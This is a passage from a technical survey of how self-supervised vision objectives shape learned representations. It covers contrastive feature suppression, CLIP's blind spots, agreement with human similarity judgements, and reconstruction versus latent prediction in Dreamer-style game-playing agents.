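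A variational autoencoder, which learns by reconstruction, was barely affected. It had to store the random number, but it also had to store information about the picture in order to rebuild it. Reconstruction therefore has an advantage when nobody knows which shortcuts the data contain. The comparison used handwritten digits, though, which suit reconstruction better than photographs do.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these datasets are artificial, but colour causes a similar problem in ordinary photographs. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so without random recolouring SimCLR relies on colour and learns much less about objects. Recolouring fixes this, but engineers had to notice the problem and judge that colour was dispensable.

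Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) showed in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* that better optimisation will not solve the problem. In a simple example, each image has a colour and a shape, both features vary evenly over a sphere, and the views change neither. An encoder that copies the colour into the latent and ignores the shape gives all views of an image the same latent and spreads the latents evenly, which minimises the loss in the limit of many comparisons. An encoder that copies only the shape does equally well. An encoder can therefore minimise the loss whether it keeps a given feature or suppresses it.

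They also trained 33 SimCLR encoders with different settings on images that varied in colour, shape and texture. Encoders with a lower loss tended to be better at recognising colour and worse at shape and texture. Choosing the encoder with the lowest loss would probably have meant choosing one of the worst at recognising shapes. Contrastive loss can therefore be as misleading as reconstruction error about what a latent contains.

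Making the recognition test harder, by lowering the temperature or comparing each image with others that resemble it, improved how well the encoder represented shape and texture but made its representation of colour worse. If all the images in a comparison have the same colour, colour cannot help to tell them apart, and training discards it. Robinson and colleagues therefore proposed adding a second loss to the ordinary one. For this loss, they shift the latents to weaken the features that currently separate the images, so the encoder has to find additional ones. This reduced feature suppression and improved results on photographs and medical images.

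*Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) proves that, in a simplified setting, an irrelevant feature suppresses the class when the feature has greater variance than the class and the latent is short. Longer latents reduced the problem in an experiment with random bits. So variance can affect which features contrastive learning captures, and some of its failures resemble those of an autoencoder whose latent is too short.

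### Captions as views

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learns by matching photographs with their captions. The caption acts as a second view of the photograph, so encoding details that captions rarely mention does little to lower the loss. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) links CLIP's errors to feature suppression because images with different meanings can have unreasonably similar latents.

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) looked for such images systematically. The researchers collected pairs of photographs whose CLIP latents were nearly the same (cosine similarity above 0.95) but whose latents in DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, were clearly different (below 0.6). They then wrote 300 simple questions about the differences between the paired photographs, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% correctly. Most of the multimodal language models of the time, many of which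 took their visual input from CLIP, did worse than guessing.

The questions fell into nine groups, including orientation, counting, viewpoint and the condition of an object. Larger CLIP-style models improved clearly in only two, colour and condition. On orientation, a model with 5 billion parameters matched 13.3% of the test pairs to the right descriptions, the same as OpenAI's model with 428 million. ImageNet accuracy predicted performance on these pairs poorly, since the model with the highest ImageNet score (84.4%) matched only 34.8% of pairs overall.

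The benchmark exaggerates how often CLIP fails, because the researchers chose image pairs that CLIP confuses. It also cannot reveal details that both CLIP and DINOv2 miss. DINOv2 is itself a joint-embedding model, and it separated these images despite being trained without captions. The failure therefore seems to come from using captions as views rather than from joint-embedding itself. A safety monitor built on CLIP may miss a visible danger that captions seldom describe, because the danger may leave almost no trace in the latent.

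Adding detail back helps somewhat. When the researchers mixed DINOv2's latents into a multimodal model, the model answered more of the visual questions but became worse at following instructions. *un²CLIP* (2025) instead fine-tunes CLIP by inverting a generator that generates images from CLIP's latents, which restores some of the pressure to preserve what a picture looks like. This method had the best average score among the repairs the paper compared, but accuracy on several groups of questions stayed below 50% even for a strong CLIP-style model.

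### What newer methods have changed

A different kind of crowding out occurred when DINOv3 was trained at large scale. Its loss has one part that matches summaries of whole images and another that matches individual patches. *DINOv3* reports that classification accuracy kept rising throughout a million-step run, but segmentation performance, which depends on the patches, began to decline after about 200,000 steps and, in the largest model, fell below its early level. The patch latents had become more like the summary of the whole image, so they carried less information about their own location.

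The repair, Gram anchoring, uses a table of how similar every patch in an image is to every other patch. If X holds the model's patch latents, scaled to length 1, and X₀ holds those of an earlier checkpoint, the extra loss is

‖XXᵀ − X₀X₀ᵀ‖²

The latents can keep changing as long as the similarities between them stay close to the earlier ones. Segmentation improved within 10,000 steps, with little effect on classification. The method depends on a good earlier checkpoint. Checkpoints from 100,000 and 200,000 steps worked about equally well, but one from a million steps did harm. Someone also had to be measuring segmentation to notice the problem.

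The benefit may not extend to every kind of local information. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) tested whether patch latents reveal what a patch looks like and whether they match the same spot across two views. A version of Gram anchoring mainly improved results on the matching test in a medium-sized model and on the appearance test in a larger one.

DINOv3 still relies on human choices about views and data. It uses two large and eight small crops of each image, and its developers selected the training images partly for their resemblance to existing benchmark datasets. In a shorter run, this selection raised accuracy on a test of identifying plant and animal species from 70.1% with unfiltered images to 87.0%. Accuracy on ImageNet rose only from 84.8% to 87.2%. The DINOv3 report describes the resulting features as unbiased towards any particular task, which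 is hard to reconcile with this selection of images.

Joint-embedding methods have relied on a collection of tricks to stop all latents from becoming equal, such as the slowly updated copies of the network in BYOL and DINO. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) replaces these tricks with one extra loss, which projects the latents onto many random directions and penalizes departures from a standard bell curve along each. Balestriero and LeCun prove that this distribution, which spreads the latents equally in every direction, is the best choice under certain assumptions when the later tasks are unknown. A large model trained this way reached 79% on ImageNet with a linear probe, and about 50 architectures trained successfully on a ten-class subset.

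This makes training more reliable, but it constrains only the shape of the distribution. Embeddings of random grain can fit a bell curve as well as embeddings of objects can. The views still determine which features the encoder keeps, and Balestriero and LeCun say that engineers design them from prior knowledge of the data. With four views per image, accuracy rose from 53.1% to 72.3% when two of the views were large crops instead of one. Balestriero and LeCun also report that LeJEPA's training loss closely tracks classification accuracy, which would let engineers choose between models without labels. However, Robinson and colleagues' encoders show why a loss that tracks accuracy on one feature may not track it on others.

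Microscope images show how much the choice of views still matters. Most of their grain comes from counting photons, and its strength varies with brightness, so adding uniform noise to the views does not imitate it properly. In *Breaking Noise Shortcuts in Self-Supervised Learning via Noise-Aligned View Generation*, Patil and Wang (2026) imitate this grain without knowing its formula. Their method learns a rescaling of brightness that makes the grain about equally strong everywhere. An existing denoiser then estimates the clean image, and the method adds fresh noise to each view before undoing the rescaling.

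They tested this on 32,266 images of single human cells, using a linear probe to identify which of seven stages of division each cell had reached. The middle columns show the results when they used only part of the method.

| Training method | Standard views | Denoising only | Fresh noise, no rescaling | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeJEPA | 47.5 | 47.6 | 73.2 | 74.4 |
| SimCLR | 46.9 | 47.3 | 74.2 | 75.5 |
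| BYOL | 63.4 | 59.6 | 46.5 | 75.7 |
| MoCo v2 | 71.5 | 66.8 | 68.1 | 75.1 |

With standard views, LeJEPA did no better than SimCLR, a method five years older. Changing only the views added 27 points. Nearly all of the gain came from adding fresh noise, as the theory of α predicts. Denoising alone barely helped either method, perhaps because both views still shared any noise the denoiser left.

MoCo v2 is also contrastive, yet it did well with standard views, so sensitivity to shared noise depends on more than the type of loss. BYOL got much worse when the fresh noise did not match the original, so adding poorly matched noise can be worse than adding none.

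Patil and Wang assume that the noise in each pixel is independent of its neighbours. This assumption suits photon noise but excludes most of what makes photographs difficult, such as backgrounds, shadows and other objects. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) still lists the failure to separate meaning from noise as a criticism of joint-embedding methods. A model cannot learn a general formula for ignoring backgrounds, because the same patch of road may be irrelevant to identifying a car but essential to deciding whether it is safe to cross.

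## Human similarity judgements: which training objectives group things as people do

A class label records that a picture shows a cat, but not that people find a cat more like a dog than like a candelabra. Psychologists measure these similarity judgements with the odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three pictures and picks the one that differs most from the other two, leaving the most similar pair. Researchers can apply the same task to any encoder, which makes it a fairly direct test of whether the encoder's latents group things as people do.

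Most of the evidence comes from THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of concrete object with common English names. The first comparisons used 1.46 million human answers. The full set has 4.70 million answers from 12,340 people, according to *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models* (2024).

The odd-one-out task has no correct answers, and people agree more on some triplets than on others. Nearly everyone removes the candelabra from "cat, dog, candelabra", but people split over "knife, table, candelabra". The dataset includes 25 answers for each of 1,000 triplets to measure this disagreement. Always choosing the most popular answer would match an individual's choice about 67% of the time, so that is the ceiling for any model. Random guessing would match it 33% of the time.

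### From latents to an answer

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, computed a model's answer from the similarity between each pair of latents,

similarity(i, j) = xᵢ·xⱼ / (‖xᵢ‖ ‖xⱼ‖)

The two most similar pictures form the pair, and the third is the odd one out.

This rule is a stricter test than a probe. Suppose a latent holds two numbers, one for the photograph's brightness and one for whether it shows an animal. The cat is (3, 1), the dog (−3, 1) and the candelabra (3, −1). A probe can read "animal" perfectly, but the cat has a similarity of 0.8 with the candelabra and −0.8 with the dog, so the model removes the dog as the odd one out. To agree with people, a latent must contain the features they care about and give them enough weight in its similarity scores.

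A second test allows some reweighting. The researchers fitted a square matrix W to the human answers, so that the predicted probability of choosing i and j as the pair is

exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(s₁₂) + exp(s₁₃) + exp(s₂₃)), where sᵢⱼ = (Wxᵢ)·(Wxⱼ)

In the example, a W that shrinks brightness to a tenth of its size gives the cat and dog a probability of 77%. The researchers fitted W on some objects and tested it on others, so W could not memorise the answers.

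### Objective against size

The table shows some of their results for one architecture, ResNet-50, and one set of images, ImageNet. RotNet learns to detect how far an image has been rotated, and Jigsaw learns to reassemble shuffled tiles.

| Training method | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Agreement with people (%) | Agreement after fitting W (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 76.9 | 50.9 | 56.0 |
| MoCo v2 (contrastive) | 66.4 | 47.9 | 55.9 |
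| SimCLR (contrastive) | 69.7 | 47.3 | 56.4 |
| Barlow Twins (joint-embedding, not contrastive) | 71.8 | 42.4 | 50.5 |
| SwAV (joint-embedding, not contrastive) | 74.9 | 42.3 | 51.8 |
| RotNet | 54.9 | 39.8 | 50.8 |
| Jigsaw | 48.6 | 39.6 | 50.1 |

The contrastive models agreed with people more often than Barlow Twins and SwAV did, even though they were worse at classification. With W, they also matched the network trained on labels. Two variants of that network with slightly different label losses agreed with people on 45.8% and 52.8% of triplets, though their ImageNet accuracy was almost identical.

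Larger and more accurate networks did little better. AlexNet classifies 57% of ImageNet pictures correctly and agreed with people on 50.5% of triplets, while NASNet-L classifies 81% correctly and agreed on 51.7%. Across all the models, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and agreement with people was only 0.10.

Muttenthaler and colleagues concluded that architecture has essentially no effect, but their controlled comparison covered only convolutional networks. The vision transformers they tested often did worse. A ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet labels scored 42.0%, and 47.9% with W, which is below Jigsaw. Architecture may not be the cause, since the training recipes also differed, but the possibility matters for judging masked autoencoders, which are usually transformers.

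To find out which concepts the latents contained, the researchers used a statistical model of the human answers that describes each object along 45 dimensions, such as how strongly it relates to animals or food. Linear regression recovered the most important dimensions well from most networks (R² above 0.7). The animal and food dimensions were easy to recover, while those for sports equipment and royal objects were difficult, especially for networks trained on ImageNet. The fit was generally worse for dimensions that explained fewer of the human answers.

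### Where masked autoencoders stand

The 2022 comparison did not include a masked autoencoder (MAE). Two later comparisons did, and in both, MAE matched human similarity judgements less closely than any other type of trained model.

Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences...*, correlated the distances between THINGS objects in each model with the distances implied by human similarity judgements. The correlation was about 0.5 for CLIP, 0.4 for SimCLR and for networks trained on labels, and 0.1 for MAE. Training the MAE further on labels raised its correlation only to about 0.25.

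A harder test matched each model's map of the objects to the human map using only the distances within each map, with no labels to identify the objects. The best CLIP models matched around 20% of the 1,854 objects correctly. No model trained on images alone beat chance at matching individual objects, but the contrastive ones put up to about 25% of objects in the right broad category, compared with about 15% for both MAE and chance.

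In *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning*, Vera (2026) compared eight trained encoders with an untrained network and raw pixels. The table gives their rank correlations with three human datasets. The first two record similarity judgements, and the third records how often people confuse ten classes of small image. CVCL learned from one child's head-camera recordings.

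| Encoder | THINGS | ImageNet pictures | Confusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP (captions) | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| CVCL (child's video) | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| ResNet-50 (labels) | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| DINOv2-base (images only) | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| ViT-B/16 (labels) | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| MAE (hidden pixels) | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| Raw pixels | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Untrained ResNet-50 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.53 |

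MAE's latents match human similarity judgements better than an untrained network's, but on ImageNet pictures they barely improve on raw pixels. Vera also built simple artificial learners that saw five pictures for each of three made-up words and then named new pictures by finding the closest average latent. The learners were right 48% of the time with MAE's latents, 46% with raw pixels and between 68% and 98% with the other trained encoders.

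One reason for the gap may be that joint-embedding training groups objects that appear together. One random crop of a dining scene may show a mug and another some food, and the loss pulls their latents together as if they were the same thing. Aubret, Triesch and Teulière estimate in *Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics* (2026) that about 15% of crop pairs from ImageNet show different kinds of object. People also tend to judge objects similar when they often occur together (a rank correlation of 0.37). A pixel loss has no term that directly pulls the mug and the food together, although a model may use one to help predict the other.

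Joint-embedding models have a few extra layers, called the projection head, which engineers normally discard after training. Aubret and colleagues also found that layers in the projection head matched human judgements better than the main encoder did.

Both comparisons may also underrate MAE because they read its final layer, whereas Yang and colleagues found that an MAE's most useful features for classification are some way before the end. Neither comparison fitted a W to the human answers, so MAE's latents may contain the features people use but give them too little weight. Vera's images were also only 32 pixels wide before enlargement. Part of MAE's deficit may come from its architecture or training recipe, since the label-trained transformer also did poorly on THINGS.

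Video models offer some evidence that a model can learn useful features but have them outweighed by others. *Generative Uncertainty as a Self-supervised Signal for Semantic Similarity Learning* (2026) reports that VideoMAEv2, which learns by reconstruction, agreed better with human judgements of which videos are alike when only 42% of the numbers in its latent representation were kept. The same method also helped V-JEPA 2.1, which predicts latents, so excess features are not limited to models trained by reconstruction.

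The existing results therefore show fairly convincingly that standard MAEs do not group objects as people do, but they are much weaker evidence that the information needed to do so is missing from the models' representations.

### Captions, labels and pictures

CLIP's good results are hard to interpret because it was trained on different pictures from SimCLR as well as with a different objective, and its captions add human descriptions of what is in each picture. *Language modulates vision* (2025) found that agreement with human ratings was lowest for MoCo, which was trained on images alone, higher for a ResNet-50 trained on labels, and highest for CLIP. Language could explain that ordering, but so could differences in training data, because the comparison used pretrained models.

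The ResNet-50 models above were all trained on the same pictures, and agreement still ranged from 39.6% to 52.8%, so the objective clearly matters. The training data may matter too. In the same 2022 comparison, a ViT-B/16 trained on the labels of ImageNet-21K scored 56.5% with W, against 50.5% for one trained on ordinary ImageNet, though the larger ViT-L/16 showed no such gain. ImageNet-21K has both many more images and finer labels, so it is unclear which of them helped.

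Captions do not seem to be necessary for high scores. A very large transformer trained on about three billion labelled images reached 61.2% with W, the same as the best image–text model, although labels, like captions, are words that people chose. The image–text models were trained on datasets ranging from 400 million to 6.6 billion images and scored between 59.9% and 61.2%, which suggests that extra data of the same kind adds little.

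A cleaner test would train models with both objectives on the same pictures. *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (2022) uses such a design to compare CLIP with SimCLR, its closest image-only equivalent, after matching their datasets and augmentations. Running the odd-one-out task on models matched this way, including an MAE trained on the same pictures, would separate the two explanations much better than another survey of published models.

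### Training on human judgements

Engineers can also train models directly to group things as people do. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) describes AligNet, which does this in three steps. Google DeepMind (2025) announced in November that *Nature* had published the paper.

First, the researchers take a large image–text model, SigLIP, and fit a linear transform of its latents to the THINGS answers, including how uncertain people were. This "teacher" agrees with people on 61.7% of triplets. Next, they sort ImageNet pictures into clusters using the teacher's latents, draw two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and record the probability q that the teacher gives to each possible pair. This yields as many artificial judgements as they want. Finally, they fine-tune a "student" model so that its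 own probabilities p match, by minimising

average of Σ q log(q/p) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

The sum runs over the three pairs in a triplet. The second term keeps the student's weights θ close to their original values θ₀, to preserve the finer distinctions the student had already learned.

To test the students, the researchers collected new odd-one-out answers from 473 people at three levels of detail. On triplets drawn from broadly different categories, the models matched the majority answer 36% to 57% of the time before fine-tuning and 66% to 69% afterwards. Individual people matched it 62% of the time, because each person has quirks that a majority vote removes. The models improved less on fine distinctions within a category. The students were also more uncertain on triplets that took people longer to answer.

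One model had placed pictures of lizards close to pictures of plants and fruit with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. After fine-tuning, it placed them closer to other animals. Fine-tuning also helped with other tasks. When the students had one labelled example per class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that models tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

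Some of these gains may come from copying a strong image–text model rather than from the human judgements. However, when AligNet and a version without the human alignment disagreed, every participant in a follow-up study agreed more often with AligNet. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) tested three methods of fitting models to human judgements, and only one raised task accuracy.

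AligNet is a task-driven objective that trains models to match human judgements, so its success does not show that people's groupings emerge from images alone. The main results cover models first trained with labels, captions or joint-embedding objectives. It would be useful to know whether a masked autoencoder could match them after the same fine-tuning.

### What similarity leaves out

The THINGS triplets are random, so most of them test broad categories. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) points out that fitting a model to them emphasises the difference between animals and tools over differences within each group. The objects are all things with common names, so the task does not cover whether someone is hurt or a promise has been kept.

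Similarity also depends on context. In an experiment that Vera reanalysed, adults learned a new word from three examples and then chose what else it could name. They extended the word to 1.1% of the more distant items in the same broad category when the examples were all of one narrow kind, such as three Dalmatians, but to 77.5% when the examples were varied, such as three different animals. The distances between the items and the examples had hardly changed. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) recounts that the psychologist Tversky rejected distance-based theories of similarity in 1977, partly because people's judgements depend on context. Nosofsky, also a psychologist, showed in 1986 that distances can still fit human judgements very well if the feature weights change with context. A single fitted W cannot do this, because its weights are the same for every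 triplet.

A larger omission from similarity judgements is preference. Two people may agree that photographs of two dams look alike but disagree about whether either dam should exist. Ratings of how pictures make people feel come a little closer to what they value. Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, used linear regression to predict such ratings from the frozen latents of 180 models. For 72 object-recognition networks, the predictions' average correlation with people's mean ratings was 0.66 for pleasantness and 0.75 for beauty. Models trained without labels did about as well. Among 24 networks with the same architecture and training images but different training tasks, those trained to recognise objects and scenes predicted the ratings best.

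So latents can be used to predict feelings that played no part in training. But a photograph of surgery may be unpleasant even though everyone involved wanted the surgery. The regression also predicts the average person's response, and individuals differ. On one set of pictures, a typical person's beauty ratings correlated at only 0.46 with the average of everyone else's.

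## Game-playing agents: small objects, moving backgrounds and the success of Dreamer

An agent that plays a video game from the screen needs a latent that encodes where things are. It also needs to anticipate the results of its moves, so many agents learn a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will change after each action. Researchers have mostly trained these models by reconstruction. Games are a convenient way to test them because an agent whose latent leaves out something important will usually score badly.

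Ha and Schmidhuber built an agent in three parts in *World Models* (2018). An autoencoder compressed each 64×64 colour frame, or 12,288 numbers, into a latent of 32 numbers for the game Car Racing and 64 for a level of the shooting game Doom. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one frame to the next, learned to predict the next latent from the current latent and the action. A very small controller then chose the actions. The autoencoder was trained without the score, on 10,000 recordings of an agent that moved at random.

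This autoencoder reproduced the brick pattern on Doom's side walls, which doesn't affect play, but failed to reproduce the road tiles in Car Racing, where the agent earns its reward by visiting tiles. Ha and Schmidhuber remarked that unsupervised learning, by definition, cannot take into account what a task will need. They suggested training the autoencoder alongside a network that predicts rewards, but warned that engineers might then have to retrain it for every new task.

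The agent nevertheless solved Car Racing. It averaged 906 points over 100 tracks, above the 900 required and the previous best reported score of 838. It could apparently steer by the shape of the road without a clear picture of the tiles, so a visible flaw in the reconstruction does not always matter for the task.

In Doom, a different omission sharply reduced how long the agent survived. The agent has to dodge fireballs, and Ha and Schmidhuber trained its controller entirely inside the world model's predictions. When they made those predictions almost deterministic, the simulated monsters stopped shooting. The agent survived 2,086 of a possible 2,100 time steps in the simulation but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than an agent that moved at random. The recurrent network caused this failure, and adding randomness to its predictions raised survival in the real game to 1,092 steps.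 An encoder that dropped the fireballs from the latent would presumably cause the same kind of failure.

### What Dreamer's world model learns from

Dreamer is the best-known descendant of this design. Its world model combines a memory h of what has happened so far with a latent z of the current frame x. From these it predicts the frame, the reward r, and whether the game continues, c. For the third version, DreamerV3, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, give the loss for one time step as

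−ln p(x | h, z) − ln p(r | h, z) − ln p(c | h, z) + L_dyn + 0.1 L_rep

The first term is the reconstruction error. In the previous version, DreamerV2, it equals half the sum of squared pixel errors plus a constant. The second and third terms penalise wrong predictions of the reward and of the end of the game.

The last two terms make the latent predictable. Let q be the probabilities that the encoder assigns to possible latents after it receives the frame, and p the probabilities that the model predicts from memory alone. Then

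L_dyn = max(1, KL[q ‖ p]) with q held fixed

L_rep = max(1, KL[q ‖ p]) with p held fixed

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when p and q are the same and grows as the prediction gets worse. L_dyn trains the model to predict the next latent. L_rep trains the encoder to produce latents that are easier to predict, which discourages it from storing information that can't be predicted from the memory. The floor of 1 nat (about 1.44 bits) switches both terms off when the mismatch is small. Without it, the encoder might produce latents that are easy to predict because they contain almost no information.

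Dreamer also trains a critic, which predicts the expected return, and an actor, which chooses actions that increase it. Both train on short sequences of latents that the world model generates, without decoding them into frames. The decoder is therefore useful mainly while the world model is being trained, when it shapes the latent.

### The cost of losing a four-pixel ball

A 64×64 frame has 4,096 pixels, so a 2×2-pixel ball covers about 0.1% of it. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the ball is white on a black background. A copy without the ball has a total squared error of 4. A brightness error of only 3% across all the other pixels would add about the same amount. Drawing the ball in the wrong place gives an error of 8, because four pixels are wrongly dark and four are wrongly light. When a decoder's input gives only a rough position for the ball, the decoder therefore has a lower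 error on average if it leaves the ball out or paints a faint smear.

The predictability term can also lead training to omit the ball. With the errors halved, as in DreamerV2, including the ball lowers the reconstruction loss by 2. If the past gives no clue to where the ball is, storing its position adds about 8.3 nats (the natural logarithm of 4,096) to L_rep, assuming that the latent's other contents already exceed the floor of 1. Training would therefore omit the ball if L_rep had a weight of 1, but keep it with a weight of 0.1, which reduces the penalty to 0.83. A ball that travels in a straight line adds less, because the memory can predict most of its position.

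Hafner and colleagues report that detailed 3D scenes needed a strong predictability penalty to remove details irrelevant to the agent, while a weak one suited games with static backgrounds, where single pixels may matter. Earlier versions of Dreamer therefore used different weights for different environments, whereas DreamerV3 uses the small weight and the floor everywhere.

Another reason static backgrounds help reconstruction is that the decoder can learn them once and store them in its weights, so they take up no room in the latent. The relevant measure is then the ball's share of the pixels that change. If the only other moving objects are two paddles of 16 pixels each, the ball makes up a ninth of the moving pixels rather than a thousandth of the image.

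A moving background removes this advantage. If the brightness of each background pixel has a variance of 0.05, a latent that captures the whole background can reduce the reconstruction loss by up to about 100 per frame, compared with 2 for the ball. This is the same problem as in the example of the warning light and the weather, except that here engineers can add or remove the moving background.

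### What happened when researchers blocked each signal

*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) provides the strongest evidence for reconstruction. Its agent, DreamerV2, was the first to reach human-level performance on a benchmark of 55 Atari games by learning its behaviour inside a world model. Hafner and colleagues tested which part of the loss shaped the latent representation by blocking one gradient at a time. When they blocked the reward gradient, for example, a network still learned to predict the reward from the latent representation, but its errors could no longer change that representation.

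In the table, a median score of 0 corresponds to random play and 1 to a professional gamer. The next column gives the average score as a fraction of the human world record, with each game capped at 1. A tie means two scores were within 5% of each other.

| Version of DreamerV2 | Median score | Capped average | Games improved | Games worsened | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.64 | 0.25 | – | – | – |
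| Reward gradients blocked | 1.68 | 0.24 | 15 | 22 | 18 |
| Image gradients blocked | 0.04 | 0.01 | 3 | 51 | 1 |

The agent barely learned to play without the image gradients. When the reward gradients were removed instead, it did about as well as before on most games, even though the encoder had no training signal showing which parts of the screen affected the score. The uncapped average fell from 11.33 to 6.18, but a few games with very high scores dominate that measure, and removing an unrelated component, layer normalisation, lowered it by a similar amount.

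So latents learned only from pixels still contained the information needed to predict rewards and choose good actions. This is evidence against a general claim that reconstruction discards what matters. Hafner and colleagues suggest that leaving past rewards out of the latent's training can help, because a latent fitted to the rewards seen so far may generalize less well to new situations.

DreamerV2 matched or outperformed other leading agents on most games but fell behind on Video Pinball. Hafner and colleagues hypothesize that the reconstruction loss provides little training signal for representing the ball because it covers only a single pixel.

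DreamerV3 extended this success to more than 150 tasks, using the same settings for all of them, and *Nature* published a version of the work in 2025. The agent learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human demonstrations. It also matched a specially tuned agent on ProcGen, a set of 16 games with randomised levels and visual distractions, so reconstruction can tolerate at least some clutter. On 14 varied tasks, Hafner and colleagues blocked either the reconstruction gradients or the gradients from predicting rewards and expected return, and found that performance again depended mainly on reconstruction.

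### Why pixels can teach more than rewards

A reward is directly relevant to the task, but it is a single number and often zero. A Minecraft episode lasts up to 36,000 steps, with 12 items to discover on the path to a diamond. Even in black and white at 64×64 pixels, a full-length episode contains about 147 million pixel values. Before the agent finds its first item, the encoder can learn almost nothing from predicting rewards, because zero is always the right prediction, but it can already learn to tell trees from stone by reconstructing images.

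This early learning matters because the agent needs to recognise a tree before it can discover that wood is useful. A reward-trained encoder faces a circular problem, since it learns to represent trees only after they have led to reward. Pixel reconstruction is a poor guide to which features matter, but it may be good enough to get the agent to the point where it can learn the rest from rewards.

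The gradient experiments don't show whether Dreamer needs to reconstruct images or could succeed with another dense training signal. When Hafner and colleagues blocked the image gradients, they put nothing in their place, so they compared reconstruction with a much sparser signal. MuZero, whose model predicts only task-specific quantities such as rewards and expected return (an approach related to value equivalence), also plays Atari well, but by Hafner and colleagues' count it needed 80 accelerator-days of computing, against 10 for DreamerV2.

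### Dreamer without a decoder

Several groups tested this in 2026 by replacing the reconstruction term with a prediction made in latent space. Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, kept DreamerV3's reward, continuation and predictability terms and its method of learning to act. They removed the decoder and added a loss based on Barlow Twins, a joint-embedding method. Let e be the encoder's output for a frame, and k a linear function of the model's full state, including its memory. For each pair of numbers, one from k and one from e, they compute the correlation C_ij across a batch of frames. The new loss is

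Σ (1 − C_ii)² + α Σ C_ij², where the second sum covers pairs with i ≠ j

The first part makes each number in k agree with the corresponding number in e. The second penalizes repeated information across different numbers, with a small weight α of 0.0005. Altered copies of the image are unnecessary because k and e serve as the two views.

Correlation ignores scale, so a feature for a tiny ball can contribute as much to this loss as a feature for the whole background, provided the encoder represents the ball. The loss does not guarantee that it will.

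To test this, Morihira and colleagues took five simulated control tasks and shrank the task-relevant objects to a few pixels. A ball on a string shrank to a twelfth of its original size, a robot arm's target to a third, and a pole the agent has to balance to a twentieth of its width. R2-Dreamer clearly outperformed DreamerV3 on these tasks. The researchers also covered parts of the image in the arm task to see which parts affected each agent's choices. R2-Dreamer's choices depended mainly on the target, while the other agents' choices depended on more scattered areas. This suggests that R2-Dreamer used the information about the target in its latent to choose its actions.

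Joint-embedding agents that rely on altered images also did badly on tiny objects. Randomly shifting the images slightly improved R2-Dreamer on 20 ordinary tasks but made it much worse on the five difficult ones. A shift that seems harmless for a large robot can remove or blur a target of a few pixels.

On the ordinary tasks and on 50 robot-arm tasks, R2-Dreamer performed about as well as DreamerV3. It trained 1.59 times faster than the researchers' own copy of DreamerV3 (4.4 hours instead of 7.0). These results support the idea that the decoder is replaceable. But the large advantage appears on a benchmark that Morihira and colleagues designed to expose the weaknesses of reconstruction, and they did not test moving backgrounds.

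Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, had been a harder case for agents without decoders. Its rewards are sparse, and the agent must explore and combine resources. *Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) trained DreamerV3's memory to predict the encoder's output for the next frame, scoring each prediction by its cosine similarity to the real output. The table compares its results with those of two earlier agents without decoders. DreamerPro matches groups of similar latents across altered images, and MuDreamer predicts actions and expected return.

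| Agent | Crafter score (%) | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 (reconstruction) | 14.5 | 11.7 |
| Dreamer-CDP | 16.2 | 9.8 |
| MuDreamer | 7.3 | 5.6 |
| DreamerPro | 4.7 | – |

Dreamer-CDP matches DreamerV3 on the Crafter score, with a difference within the noise (p = 0.10), but it collected less total reward. The Crafter score gives extra weight to rare achievements, so reaching something new in 1% of games counts for more than improving a familiar skill from 90% to 100%. Dreamer-CDP may explore slightly more widely but perform familiar skills less reliably. The DreamerV3 figures come from earlier papers, so the comparison is less exact than if both agents had been run afresh.

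How reconstruction is replaced matters. Removing the new prediction term lowered Dreamer-CDP's score to 3.2%, consistent with the DreamerV2 result that rewards alone provide too little signal. Removing instead the terms that make the latent predictable lowered it to 6.3%. Blocking the reward gradients had a smaller effect, lowering it to 12.7%. Dreamer-CDP therefore learns its latent mostly from prediction, with some help from rewards.

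### Learning before there is a task

*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training the latent without letting task rewards shape the world model during exploration. Those rewards could train only a separate predictor. The agents explored without a task, driven by intrinsic rewards such as a bonus for reaching states that the model predicts badly. The study combined 24 of these exploration rules with three ways of training the latent: DreamerV3's reconstruction, R2-Dreamer's loss, and NE-Dreamer's prediction of the encoder's output for the next frame.

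The researchers then tested how well an agent could perform a real task with the resulting model. Reconstruction combined with curiosity was the strongest approach overall, and it did particularly well when agents had to act from images without any practice on the task. In Craftax, a faster version of Crafter, the best combination reached 51% of the score of an agent trained on the task. After 500,000 steps of practice, the best reconstruction-based agent scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent that started from scratch.

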